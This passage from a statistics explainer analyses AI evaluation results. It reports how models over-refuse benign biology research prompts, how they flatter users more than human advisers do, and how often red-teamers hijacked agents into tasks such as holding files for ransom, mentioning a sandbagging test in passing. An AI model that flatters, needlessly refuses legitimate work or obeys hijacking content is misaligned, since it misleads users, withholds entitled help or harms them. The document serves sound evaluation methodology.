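The table applies this formula to two models, one with a rate of 1% per attempt and the other with a rate of 10%.

| Attempts | First model | Second model | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 9 points | 10 | 11 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 65.1% | 56 points | 6.8 | 18 |
| 25 | 22.2% | 92.8% | 71 points | 4.2 | 45 |
| 50 | 39.5% | 99.5% | 60 points | 2.5 | 296 |

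As the number of attempts grows, the ratio falls toward 1, because a persistent attacker eventually hijacks both models. The difference rises and then falls. The odds ratio keeps growing, because the second model's chance of resisting every attempt shrinks much faster than the first model's. A tenfold gap can therefore become a ratio of 2.5 or an odds ratio of nearly 300 without any change in either model. The average number of attempts an attacker needs to hijack each model stays the same, at 100 for the first and 10 for the second.

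CAISI's earlier study, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, measured how repeated attempts affect the success of attacks on an agent based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It reports results for five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to holding a user's files for ransom. The average success rate rose from 57% with a single attempt to 80% with 25 attempts at each attack, an increase of 23 points, or 1.4-fold. The share of attacks that failed fell by more than half, from 43% to 20%.

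The formula doesn't predict this result if p is set to the average rate of 57%, because an attacker would then be almost certain to succeed within 25 attempts. Success rates vary widely between attacks, and repetition helps much less with those that almost never work. Suppose the five tasks had success rates of 95%, 90%, 70%, 30% and 0%. Their mean is 57%, but after 25 attempts the first four would almost always succeed and the fifth never would, for an average of 80%. These rates are invented, but CAISI does report that some tasks succeeded far more often than others. Applying the formula to each attack separately and then averaging the results avoids this error.

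CAISI also found that the tasks where attacks succeeded most often were not always the most harmful, and recommends reporting each task's success rate alongside the average. An average that counts a harmless email and a ransom demand equally may show which model attackers can hijack more often, but not which model would cause more damage.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public competition in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 frontier models. They succeeded at least once against every model, so if the measure is whether anyone ever hijacked the model, all 13 have a rate of 100% and the ratio between any two is 1. If the measure is the success rate per attempt, the ratio between the most vulnerable model and the most resistant is 16.7. In the competition's figures, participants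 succeeded in 1,670 of 19,630 attempts (8.5%) against the former and 61 of 11,969 (0.5%) against the latter.

These figures include the counts, so a reader can calculate an interval, which is impossible for the DeepSeek ratio. The method used above for covert actions gives a 95% interval from about 13 to 22. The real uncertainty is larger because the method treats the attempts as independent, while participants could learn from earlier attempts and some were surely more skilled than others.

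### How a judge's errors change each statistic

A judge's missed cases and false alarms affect the difference, the ratio and the odds ratio in different ways. Let π be the true rate of the behavior, s the judge's sensitivity, and f its false-positive rate, which is 1 minus its specificity. The judge will then on average report

observed rate = sπ + f(1 − π).

The first term is the real cases that it catches, and the second is its false alarms. If the judge is equally accurate for models A and B, subtracting one observed rate from the other gives

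observed difference = (s − f)(π<sub>A</sub> − π<sub>B</sub>).

Missed cases and false alarms shrink the difference to s − f times its true value, whatever the true rates are. With no false alarms, the ratio of the observed rates is sπ<sub>A</sub>/sπ<sub>B</sub>, so s cancels. A judge that misses three cases in ten but raises no false alarms therefore leaves the ratio unchanged and makes the difference 30% too small.

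False alarms distort the ratio, especially for rare behaviors. Suppose the true rates are 12% and 0.5%, a ratio of 24, and the judge catches every real case but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The measured rates would be about 12.9% and 1.5%. The ratio falls to 8.6 because the false alarms triple the smaller rate but raise the larger one by only about 7%. The difference barely changes, from 11.5 to 11.4 points.

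Missed cases nearly cancel in the odds ratio when the behavior is rare, because the odds are then close to the rate itself. They don't cancel when the behavior is common. If the true rates are 90% and 50%, the odds are 9 and 1, and the odds ratio is 9. If a judge catches 70% of each model's cases, the measured rates are 63% and 35%. The ratio of the rates is still 1.8, but the odds are now 1.70 and 0.54, and the odds ratio is only 3.2. The odds ratio changes because it also depends on how often the behavior does not occur. The missed cases raise that share from 10% to 37% for one model and from 50% to 65% for the other, a much larger relative change for the first.

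| True rates | Judge | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12%, 0.5% | No errors | 11.5 points | 24 | 27.1 |
| 12%, 0.5% | Misses 30% of cases | 8.1 points | 24 | 26.1 |
| 12%, 0.5% | 1% false alarms | 11.4 points | 8.6 | 9.7 |
| 90%, 50% | No errors | 40 points | 1.8 | 9.0 |
| 90%, 50% | Misses 30% of cases | 28 points | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 90%, 50% | 1% false alarms | 39.6 points | 1.8 | 8.9 |

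The CCP narrative scores are low enough for false alarms to matter. R1-0528's rate in Chinese, 25.7%, is 18.4 times the lowest US rate, 1.4%. To correct for false alarms, we subtract the judge's false-alarm rate, f, from both rates before dividing. If f were 0.5%, the true ratio would be 25.2/0.9, or 28. No observed rate should be much lower than f, and the lowest in the evaluation was R1's 0.9% in English, so f was probably no higher than about 0.9%, at least in English. At that limit the ratio would be about 50. The true ratio could thus be anywhere from 18 to 50, while the difference would stay close to 24 points if the judge caught every real case.

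All of this assumes that the judge is equally accurate for both models. If it detects 90% of one model's talking points and 60% of the other's, two models with identical behavior will appear to differ by a ratio of 1.5. Such a gap could arise if the models respond in different languages, or if one states a claim outright and the other only implies it.

### When attack success rates are comparable

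Chouldechova and colleagues argue in *Comparison Requires Valid Measurement* that many published comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions that researchers draw from them. They say the rates must estimate comparable quantities, which requires comparable malicious goals, definitions of success and ways of combining attempts. The measurement must also be valid for each system, so that a counted success is really a case of the harm in question.

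The strength of the attacks can affect the results more than the difference between two models does. In CAISI's study of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of tests, and new attacks developed for that model succeeded in 81%. If another model's rate were 90% under both sets of attacks, it would be 8.2 times Claude's rate under the existing attacks and 1.1 times under the new ones. Using the same attacks on every model doesn't fully solve the problem, because developers may have trained one model to resist those attacks and not another.

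CAISI's later hijacking tests instead look for the best attack on each model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which evaluates a model from another Chinese developer, used 31 publicly available attacks. For each model, malicious task and route of attack, the researchers chose the attack that succeeded most often on one set of tests, then measured its success on new ones. Choosing the best attack is closer to what a real attacker would do, and measuring it on new tests avoids inflating the success rates, which would proportionally affect the safest models most. Suppose 31 attacks each have a true success rate of 1%, and researchers try each of them in 100 tests. By luck alone, the best of the 31 will succeed in about 3.5% of its tests on average. For a model where every attack has a true rate of 50%, the best will succeed in about 60%. Reporting those two results would reduce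 the ratio between the models from 50 to about 17.

The ranking of models can depend on the test procedure. None of the 31 attacks hijacked GLM-5.2 in CAISI's tests, so its hijacking rate was zero and other models' rates cannot be expressed as multiples of it. CAISI then used an automated system that develops new attacks against a particular model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds of these attacks than the other models with downloadable weights, but fewer than the closed American models. A reader might conclude from the first test alone that GLM-5.2 could not be hijacked.

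A comparison should also state exactly what was tested. CAISI ran the DeepSeek and GLM models on its own computers, using the published weights. In the 2026 evaluation, it tested the American models through their developers' services with the usual safeguards on, including separate filters where the developer used them. CAISI says this matches how people would use each model, with the Chinese models running on users' own machines. The comparison therefore helps a company choosing between those two options, but it can't separate the effect of the models' training from that of the added safeguards. CAISI warns that testing the Chinese developers' own services might produce different results.

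CAISI's tests of malicious requests count a response if an AI judge considers it "fully compliant". CAISI also measured how much relevant detail each response contained, and found that jailbreaks often reduced the detail in GLM-5.2's answers. Two models could therefore comply equally often while one gave much less useful help. The 94% and 8% in the DeepSeek announcement are rates of response and don't measure how useful the responses were.

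### Rates and error bars in CAISI's 2026 reports

CAISI's more recent reports generally give rates where the DeepSeek announcement gave ratios, but they vary in how they show uncertainty. In its May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) lists the model's success rates on nine tests of ability as whole percentages with no error bars. It also combines them into an overall score with a 95% interval. V4 Pro scored 800 ± 28 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 ± 28.

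That score is on a log-odds scale, where 400 points correspond to a tenfold change in the odds of solving a given task. The 460-point gap is therefore an odds ratio of about 14, much larger than the ratios for most of the individual tests. On a set of cybersecurity challenges, for example, GPT-5.5 solved 71% and V4 Pro an estimated 32%, an odds ratio of 5.2. Part of the reason is that the overall score compares the models on a single task of fixed difficulty, while each test mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose the weaker of two models solves an easy task 90% of the time and a hard one 1% of the time. If the stronger model has 14 times the odds on each task, it will solve them 99% and 12% of the time. The averages over both tasks are about 56% for the stronger model and 46% for the weaker, an odds ratio of only 1.5.

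The July report on GLM-5.2 is more detailed, with a table of abilities that gives each rate with a standard error, such as 39.3% ± 2.9 on the cybersecurity challenges. A 95% interval would be about twice as wide, from 33.6% to 45.0%. The chart of hijacking rates also uses standard errors, but the charts of overall ability use 95% intervals, as does a chart in the evaluation of Kimi K3 that CAISI conducted with the UK AI Security Institute. Readers who compare error bars from different charts without checking the captions could misjudge the uncertainty by a factor of about two.

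The GLM-5.2 table lists GPT-5.5's score on a 30-problem mathematics test as 100.0% ± 0.0, which illustrates the problem with zero counts described earlier. If GPT-5.5 attempted each problem once, its true error rate on similar problems could be as high as about 10%, according to the rule of three.

The captions mention no error bars for the rates at which models comply with malicious requests. The cybersecurity part of that test has only 30 requests. If a model complied with 3 of them, its rate would be 10%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3% to 26% (using the Wilson method, which suits small samples). A second model that complied with 6 of 30 would appear twice as compliant because of only three more responses.

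In its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, CAISI found that the model echoed about 26% of CCP talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. CAISI had added questions since the DeepSeek evaluation, and it warned readers not to compare the new scores directly with the old ones. It also ran R1 and R1-0528 on the new questions so that readers could compare all three models on the same test. *Red Lines* nevertheless lists Kimi's score after the original DeepSeek scores, as evidence that Chinese models are moving closer to the party's views with each generation.

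## Refusal rates on biology research prompts

Covert actions and hijackings are always failures, but a refusal is a failure only on some prompts. A model should refuse to help someone make a toxin more potent, but refusing to help with a routine protein experiment holds up legitimate research. A test of refusal therefore needs at least two rates for each model, one on harmless prompts and one on dangerous ones, and someone has to decide how to combine them.

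*RefusalBench* (2026) tested 19 models in May 2026 on 141 prompts about protein design, grouped into 47 bundles of three. Each bundle repeats one task with three target proteins, one benign, one borderline and one "dual-use". A dual-use protein comes from a source that is on an official control list or requires a high-containment laboratory. Each model answered every prompt five times, which gives about 235 replies per model at each risk level. AI judges sorted the replies into five categories, and the refusal rate is the share that declined the task outright or deflected it.

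A low refusal rate on benign prompts means little if a model never refuses anything, so the researchers wrote another 15 prompts that ask for practical help with a harmful goal and mention no medical or defensive purpose. They expected a well-behaved model to refuse these at least 95% of the time, and eight of the 19 models did. Seven of the eight refused in all 75 trials. The other, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused in 72, and one fewer refusal would have put it below 95%. Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused only once in 75 trials. The remaining eight models refused between 9% and 89% of the time.

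The live *RefusalBench* leaderboard now includes a ninth passing model, Claude Opus 4.8, which a partly different panel of judges scored. The nine models' refusal rates on benign prompts range from 3% for xAI's Grok 4.20 to 91% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6.

### Counting refusals or counting answers

The published percentages correspond to 7 refusals for Grok and 215 for Kimi, each in 235 benign trials. The table compares Kimi with Grok, first by refusals and then by answers, defined here as all replies that were not refusals.

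| Statistic | Counting refusals | Counting answers |
|---|---|---|
| Rates (Kimi, Grok) | 91.5%, 3.0% | 8.5%, 97.0% |
| Difference | +88.5 points | −88.5 points |
| Ratio | 30.7 | 1/11.4 |
| Odds ratio | 350 | 1/350 |

"Kimi refuses 31 times as often" and "Grok answers 11 times as often" describe the same replies. As in the earlier flattery example, only the ratio changes in size when we count answers instead of refusals, here from 31 to 11. Most of the uncertainty in the first ratio comes from Grok's small number of refusals (7), and most of the uncertainty in the second comes from Kimi's small number of answers (20). If we treat all the replies as independent, the 95% intervals are 15 to 64 for the refusal ratio and 7.5 to 17 for the answer ratio.

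The odds ratio of 350 is the product of the two ratios, 30.7 × 11.4, so it is far too large to read as "times as likely". *RefusalBench* makes this mistake when it says that Anthropic's models are 45.5 times more likely to refuse benign prompts about enzyme design than benign prompts about structure prediction. The 45.5 is an odds ratio. The refusal rates are 83.6% and 10.1%, so refusal is 8.3 times as likely for enzyme design.

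Medical statisticians have long debated which outcome to count. Huitfeldt (2022), in *Mindel C. Sheps*, traces the question to *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, a 1958 paper by the physician and biostatistician Mindel Sheps. One problem Huitfeldt raises is that a ratio taken from one group can give impossible results in another. Suppose a new safety filter raised one model's refusal rate from 3.0% to 91.5%, and its developer wanted to predict the effect on a second model that refuses 5% of prompts. Multiplying 5% by the refusal ratio of 30.7 gives an impossible refusal rate of 154%. Dividing the second model's 95% answer rate by the answer ratio of 11.4 gives a possible answer rate of 8.3%.

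How alarming a change sounds also depends on whether it is reported in refusals or in answers. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes 542 biology prompts, of which models should refuse 398 and answer 144. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Grok 4.7's refusal rate on the hazardous prompts fell from 88.5% to about 80% in roughly a month. In relative terms, refusals fell by about 10%, while answers to hazardous prompts rose by nearly three quarters, from 11.5% to about 20%. The increase in answers is the more useful figure for anyone worried about misuse, because the harm comes from the answers.

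### Youden's J

To combine the two kinds of prompt in one number, *RefusalBench* uses Youden's J, which statisticians developed for medical tests:

J = refusal rate on dangerous prompts − refusal rate on benign prompts.

J is 1 for a model that refuses every dangerous prompt and no benign ones. It is 0 for a model that refuses everything, refuses nothing or refuses at random, and negative for a model that refuses benign prompts more often than dangerous ones. Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, also interprets J using one dangerous and one benign prompt picked at random. J is the chance that the model refuses only the dangerous prompt, minus the chance that it refuses only the benign one.

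Dividing the same two rates can rank models in the opposite order, as two invented models show.

| Statistic | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate, dangerous prompts | 99% | 60% |
| Refusal rate, benign prompts | 5% | 1% |
| J | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Ratio of refusal rates, dangerous to benign | 20 | 60 |
| Ratio of answer rates, benign to dangerous | 95 | 2.5 |

Model 1 has the higher J, but Model 2 has three times the ratio of refusal rates. That ratio measures how strongly a refusal indicates that a prompt was dangerous. Suppose 100 of 10,000 prompts are dangerous. Model 1 refuses 99 of them along with 495 benign prompts, so one in six of its refusals is justified. Model 2 refuses 60 dangerous prompts and 99 benign ones, so about 38% of its refusals are justified. But Model 2 also answers 40 dangerous prompts, while Model 1 answers only one. The ratio of answer rates reflects this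 weakness and puts Model 1 far ahead, whereas J is the same whether we count refusals or answers.

### How the rankings move

The next table shows seven of the 19 models. Numbers in brackets are ranks among all 19.

| Model | Benign | Dual-use | Overall refusal rate | J, dual-use prompts | J, 15 dangerous prompts | Ratio, dual-use to benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 94.6% (1) | 0.04 (13) | 0.09 (15) | 1.04 |
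| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 90.9% (2) | 0.23 (7) | 0.23 (12) | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 100% | 74.6% (5) | 0.68 (2) | 0.68 (5) | 3.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% (7) | 0.79 (1) | 0.97 (1) | 27 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4.3% | 42.1% | 20.7% (8) | 0.38 (5) | 0.06 (16) | 9.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 7.8% (10) | 0.13 (8) | 0.92 (2) | 4.4 |
| GLM-5 | 0.4% | 8.9% | 3.3% (12) | 0.09 (9) | 0.73 (4) | 21 |

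Kimi has the highest overall refusal rate but ranks 13th by J, because it refuses benign prompts almost as often as dual-use ones. Grok ranks seventh by overall refusal rate and first by J. Ranking by the ratio would put GLM-5 far above Claude Sonnet 4.6, although GLM-5 answered 91% of the dual-use prompts. GLM-5's ratio of 21 also depends on a single benign refusal. With two benign refusals, the ratio would have been about 10, and with none it would have been undefined.

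*RefusalBench* also reports that J fell by 65% between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, from 0.67 to 0.23. Both versions refused every dual-use prompt, so the whole fall comes from a 43-point rise in benign refusals. The same rise would have been a 43% fall for a model that started with a J of 1, and an 87% fall for one that started at 0.5. A percentage change in J therefore says little without the underlying rates. (The UK AI Security Institute's results on unsanctioned behavior also involve comparing two changes rather than two rates.)

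J also depends on which prompts count as dangerous. The paper mainly uses the dual-use prompts, while the leaderboard uses the 15 clearly dangerous ones. Switching from the dual-use prompts to those 15 moves Gemini 3.1 Pro from eighth place to second and GPT-5.4 Mini from fifth to 16th. The dual-use prompts keep a legitimate research context, so refusing one is not always right. BioTIER puts comparable topics in a middle category that verified researchers should be able to ask about. Scoring may explain part of GPT-5.4 Mini's fall, because a program scored the 15 prompts by looking for refusal phrases and could have missed the indirect refusals that this model often gives.

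J can be negative with a third kind of dangerous prompt, which hides the hazard in material such as an attached protein sequence. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) used such prompts, along with routine tasks that openly mentioned toxins and pathogens. Nearly all of the 16 tested combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. Most of the refusals came from filters that developers run separately from the model, which seemed to react to alarming words.

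### What J assumes about costs

In *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, Smits (2010) quotes Youden's statement that the index "assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives". For refusal rates, a false positive is a benign prompt refused and a false negative is a dangerous prompt answered. Smits shows that the statement holds only when positive and negative cases are equally common. J gives equal weight to one percentage point of each rate, but a point of one rate can represent many more prompts than a point of the other.

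Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 biology prompts a model receives are dangerous. A rise of one percentage point in harmful answers to the dangerous prompts is then one extra harmful answer, while the same rise in refusals of the benign prompts is 999 extra refusals. J counts the two rises equally, so it treats one harmful answer as 999 times as bad as one needless refusal. That weight comes from the mix of prompts, not from a judgment about harm, and it would fall to 99 if one prompt in 100 were dangerous.

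Researchers can instead state the weight openly. *Evaluating cutpoints for the MHI-5 and MCS using the GHQ-12*, a study of mental health questionnaires, gives a weighted sum of the two error rates. In a slightly rearranged form, it is

cost = w × (share of dangerous prompts answered) + (share of benign prompts refused),

where a lower cost is better. When w is 1, the cost equals 1 − J, so the ranking is the same as J's. Of the two invented models, Model 2 comes out ahead only if w is below about 0.1, meaning that a point of benign refusals matters nearly ten times as much as a point of dangerous answers.

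The real ranking is much more sensitive to w. Grok leads on the dual-use prompts when w is 1, but it answered 18.3% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overtakes it when w exceeds 1.6, Claude Opus 4.7 when w exceeds 4, and Kimi when w exceeds 6.5. In the other direction, Llama 3.3 70B, which refuses almost nothing, beats Grok if a point of benign refusals counts more than about 27 times as much as a point of dual-use answers. Wintermute and colleagues argue that no single refusal profile is correct, because a public chatbot and a restricted platform for verified scientists should not have to meet the same standard.

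### Fifteen prompts, five times each

For the seven models that refused all 75 of the clearly dangerous requests, *RefusalBench* gives a 95% interval from 95.1% to 100%. This calculation treats the 75 replies as independent, but they come from only 15 prompts. Survey statisticians correct for such repetition with the design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, applies to AI evaluation. With m replies to each prompt and a correlation of ρ between them, it is

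design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1).

Dividing the number of replies by the design effect gives the number of independent replies that would be equally informative. If a model always treats a prompt the same way, ρ is 1, the design effect is 5, and 75 replies are only as informative as 15 independent ones. The benchmark's results suggest that ρ can be high. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each refused about a third of the benign prompts, yet their outcomes differed in only 6 of 703 matched trials across all three risk levels. This agreement would be very unlikely if each reply were largely random.

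With 15 independent replies, the interval for a perfect score would run from 80% to 100%, so even that score would not show that a model meets the 95% standard. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 60 different prompts, all refused. For a mid-range model such as Alibaba's Qwen3 Next 80B, which scored 48%, the published interval of 37% to 59% would widen to between 26% and 71%.

The same problem affects J, because the paper calculates its interval as it would for any difference between two independent rates. On the dual-use prompts, Grok's interval is 0.73 to 0.84 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's is 0.62 to 0.74. Grok's lead is 0.11, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.19. If all five replies to a prompt always agreed, the interval for the lead would widen to between −0.07 and 0.29, and Grok might not be ahead. Comparing the two models bundle by bundle, as Miller recommends, could narrow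 it again. Kimi's J is close to zero and far below Grok's under either assumption.

Comparisons between developers are even less certain, because their precision depends on the number of models as well as the number of prompts. *RefusalBench* estimates that the odds of refusal are 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. The interval is 15 to 30 when the calculation groups replies by prompt, and 6 to 78 when it groups them by model. The wider interval is the relevant one for comparing developers, because only four of the 18 models in that analysis were Anthropic's.

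## Sycophancy measured against human advice

Comparing two models can show which one flatters users more, but not whether both flatter too much. Some researchers therefore use people as the baseline. The best-known result comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, who reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 AI models affirm users' actions "50% more than humans do". The version that *Science* published under the same title on March 26, 2026 (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) put the figure at 49%. Both figures are differences in percentage points. On ordinary requests for advice, people affirmed the user in 39% of cases and the models did so in 87%, more than twice as often.

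### Three datasets and one headline

The study measured the share of responses that approved of what the user had done or planned to do, counting only responses that clearly approved or disapproved. It used three sets of prompts. The first was 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, each paired with a human answer, usually the top-voted reply on Reddit. The second was 2,000 posts about personal conflicts from r/AmITheAsshole, the Reddit forum that Klem and Peters also used. The third was about 6,500 statements, without human answers, that mention harmful or irresponsible acts such as forging a signature. The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash.

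An appendix to the 2025 version lists each model's counts for the first and third sets, so a reader can recompute those averages.

| Prompts | Human rate | Mean model rate | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice | 39.1% | 87.4% | 48.3 points | 2.2 |
| Forum posts | 0% | 51% | 51 points | undefined |
| Harmful acts | not measured | 47.4% | – | – |

The models approved most often on the requests for advice, but the difference from humans is larger on the forum posts. The headline figure is close to the average of the two differences. It can't be an average of ratios, because the forum posts have no ratio. According to the *Science* abstract, the gap held "even when queries involved deception, illegality, or other harms", but the dataset built to test such cases has no human rate for comparison.

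Read literally, "49% more often" than the human rate of 39% would be 58%. The models' actual rate was 123% higher than the human rate, so the ambiguous wording makes the finding sound smaller here. Fortune (2026) repeated that chatbots affirmed users "49% more often than other humans did". Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* ("What is AI sycophancy?"), noticed the problem in English-language coverage and explained that the figure should be read as percentage points, as a Korean newspaper had reported. A caption in The Decoder avoids the ambiguity by noting that even the least sycophantic model far exceeds the human rate. That model, Mistral-7B, approved 77% of the time.

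Elsewhere in the same article, a percentage does mean a relative change. In one experiment, people who read a sycophantic reply rated themselves 2.04 points more "in the right" on a scale from 1 to 7, which the article reports as an increase of roughly 62%. That percentage depends on where the scale starts, and would have been 89% if the same seven options had been numbered 0 to 6. In another result, 75% of participants' letters to the other person in the conflict contained an apology or admission of fault after a non-sycophantic reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one. This difference can be reported as a one-third drop in the share of letters with an apology or admission, or as a doubling of the share with neither.

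*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the team's related ELEPHANT benchmark paper, reported that models "preserve face 47% more than humans", meaning that they protect the user's self-image. This wording is ambiguous because "47% more" can be read as a relative increase, while the 47 is the average of four differences in percentage points. The average rates are about 77% for models and 30% for humans, a relative increase of about 157%. The final version, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), uses "percentage points" and gives both rates for each behavior.

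| Behavior in requests for advice | Humans | Models | Difference | Ratio | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding direct guidance | 21% | 84% | 63 points | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| Validating the user's feelings | 22% | 72% | 50 points | 3.3 | 0.64 |
| Accepting the user's framing | 60% | 88% | 28 points | 1.5 | 0.70 |

The normalized score uses the human rate as the floor and 100% as the ceiling. Accepting the user's framing ranks last by difference and by ratio, but it ranks above validation on the normalized score, because humans already accepted the framing 60% of the time, which left the models less room to exceed them. For any one behavior, the models rank in the same order on all these scales because they share the same human baseline.

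### A human rate of zero

For the 2,000 forum posts, the researchers used the verdict in each post's top comment as the human judgment instead of asking people to judge the posts afresh. They kept only posts where that verdict was "You're the Asshole", so the human rate of siding with the writer is zero by construction. The difference between the models' rate and the human rate is therefore just the models' rate, 51%, and the ratio is undefined.

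The usual remedies for a zero count don't help here, because they are meant for zeros that arise by chance, as in OpenAI and Apollo's sandbagging test. The rule of three would put the human rate below 0.15% and the ratio above 340. Adding half an event to each count would give a ratio of about 2,000.

Human readers would not agree with every top comment. If a second group sided with the writer on 20% of these posts, the difference would be 31 points and the ratio 2.6. The *Science* article reports that the finding also held against the judgments of online crowdworkers. This is a better test because the researchers had not used those judgments to choose the posts.

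Selecting the posts this way also makes any mistake by a model look like flattery. For the main result, the researchers told the models to answer only "YTA" or "NTA", the forum's abbreviations for guilty and not guilty. A coin toss would side with the writer half the time, almost exactly as often as the models did on average. When the models could answer freely, they did so 56% of the time on average.

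The first version of ELEPHANT tested eight models on 2,000 posts where the top comment blamed the writer and 2,000 where it cleared them, which makes it possible to separate leniency from error. Across all 4,000 posts, the human rate is again 50% because of how the posts were chosen. The table shows how often models sided with the writer.

| Model | Writer blamed by humans | Writer cleared by humans | Both halves | Difference from humans |
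|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52% | 95% | 73.5% | +23.5 points |
| Llama-3 8B | 65% | 79% | 72% | +22 points |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 45% | 85% | 65% | +15 points |
| Mistral-7B | 37% | 56% | 46.5% | −3.5 points |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 53% | 35.5% | −14.5 points |
| Average of all eight | 44% | 75% | 59.5% | +9.5 points |

On the first half alone, every model looks more lenient than humans. Over both halves, the average excess falls from 44 points to 9.5, and three of the eight models (the third is Llama-4 Scout) side with the writer less often than humans do. Llama-3 8B is the most lenient model on the first half, but GPT-4o is slightly more lenient over both. Nearly all of GPT-4o's mistakes favored the writer, which fits sycophancy, while Gemini was more often too harsh.

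A half-and-half mix is also artificial. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work finding that the forum clears writers disproportionately often. If it cleared more than about 64% of them, and the models' rates stayed the same in each group, the average model would side with writers less often than humans do. So the sign of the difference depends on which posts the researchers choose.

The final version of ELEPHANT includes a test that doesn't require humans to be right. It uses two sides of the same conflict, a design Klem and Peters later used. Deciding each verdict by coin toss would clear both narrators 25% of the time. The 11 models cleared both 48% of the time on average, ranging from 15% for Claude and Gemini to 68% for Llama-3 8B. The human rate is again zero, this time because the researchers assume that a person would side with only one party.

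### What a human baseline adds

The human approval rate for ordinary advice is based on 943 answers that took a position, of which 369 approved. If we treat the models' average as exact, the 95% interval for the ratio of 2.2 is 2.1 to 2.4, far narrower than an interval based on a handful of events. More importantly, human advisers approved of the same kinds of actions less than half as often as the models did, which rules out the explanation that a model approves 87% of the time simply because the people asking mostly behave well.

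The statements about harmful acts lack this check. Two students reviewed a sample, and one judged that 85% of the statements mentioned actions that would be harmful to affirm, while the other judged that 97% did. Some approval was reasonable, then, and a model rate of 47% is probably too high. But the models' rate would be 2.4 times the human rate if people approved 20% of the time, and only 1.2 times if people approved 40% of the time.

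A human baseline can also show when a correction has gone too far. In one ELEPHANT experiment, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to accept users' framing less when appropriate. On requests for advice, it then accepted the framing about 2% of the time, 58 points below the human rate of 60%. A developer who looked only at the model's rate might take this for a great success.

Most of the human answers were the ones Reddit users had voted to the top, and 39 came from professional columnists. They represent popular public advice from strangers rather than a random sample of advisers, and may be blunter than a friend's advice. After Meng questioned the baseline in a letter to *Science*, the researchers replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* that "any single human baseline is an imperfect comparison point", because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, among other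 roles. According to Simanaitis Says (2026), a blog that quotes the July exchange, the researchers also accepted that closeness to the person asking may shape an adviser's answer. The human rate in the study therefore describes one kind of adviser and doesn't establish how often a model should approve.

### Leaving out the answers that take no side

The 39% and 87% figures cover only a minority of the answers. The researchers excluded answers that approved implicitly or stayed neutral, because human annotators could not reliably tell the two apart. This removed 68% of the human answers and, depending on the model, 57% to 86% of the model answers. Putting the excluded answers back in the denominator changes the difference between the two percentages much more than their ratio.

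| Share of answers that explicitly approve | Humans | Mean of 11 models | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Among answers that take a side | 39.1% | 87.4% | 48.3 points | 2.2 |
| Among all answers | 12.3% | 25.0% | 12.6 points | 2.0 |

For once, the ratio is the more stable statistic, because the exclusions inflated both rates roughly threefold.

The wider denominator also changes how some models compare with humans. Mistral-7B explicitly approved in 11.0% of all its answers, less often than humans, while Qwen, at 12.4%, approved about as often as humans. (The 2025 version describes both as below the human rate.) But Mistral-7B also explicitly disapproved in only 3.2% of its answers, compared with 19.2% for humans and an average of 3.3% for all 11 models. The models therefore differ from humans more consistently in how rarely they disapprove than in how often they approve.

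### GPT-4o and GPT-5

The final ELEPHANT paper also compares two generations of OpenAI's models. It reports most results as differences from a baseline, so the rates below were calculated by adding the baseline back and are accurate to about a percentage point.

| Behavior | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Difference | Ratio, GPT-5 to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validating feelings (advice) | 78% | 66% | −12 points | 0.85 |
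| Avoiding direct guidance (advice) | 99% | 53% | −46 points | 0.54 |
| Accepting framing (advice) | 94% | 82% | −12 points | 0.87 |
| Accepting doubtful assumptions | 84% | 95% | +11 points | 1.13 |
| Clearing both sides of a conflict | 40% | 22% | −18 points | 0.55 |

GPT-5 was less sycophantic on four of the five measures. Its scores for avoiding direct guidance and for clearing both sides of blame fell by almost the same proportion, but the first fell by 46 points and the second by 18.

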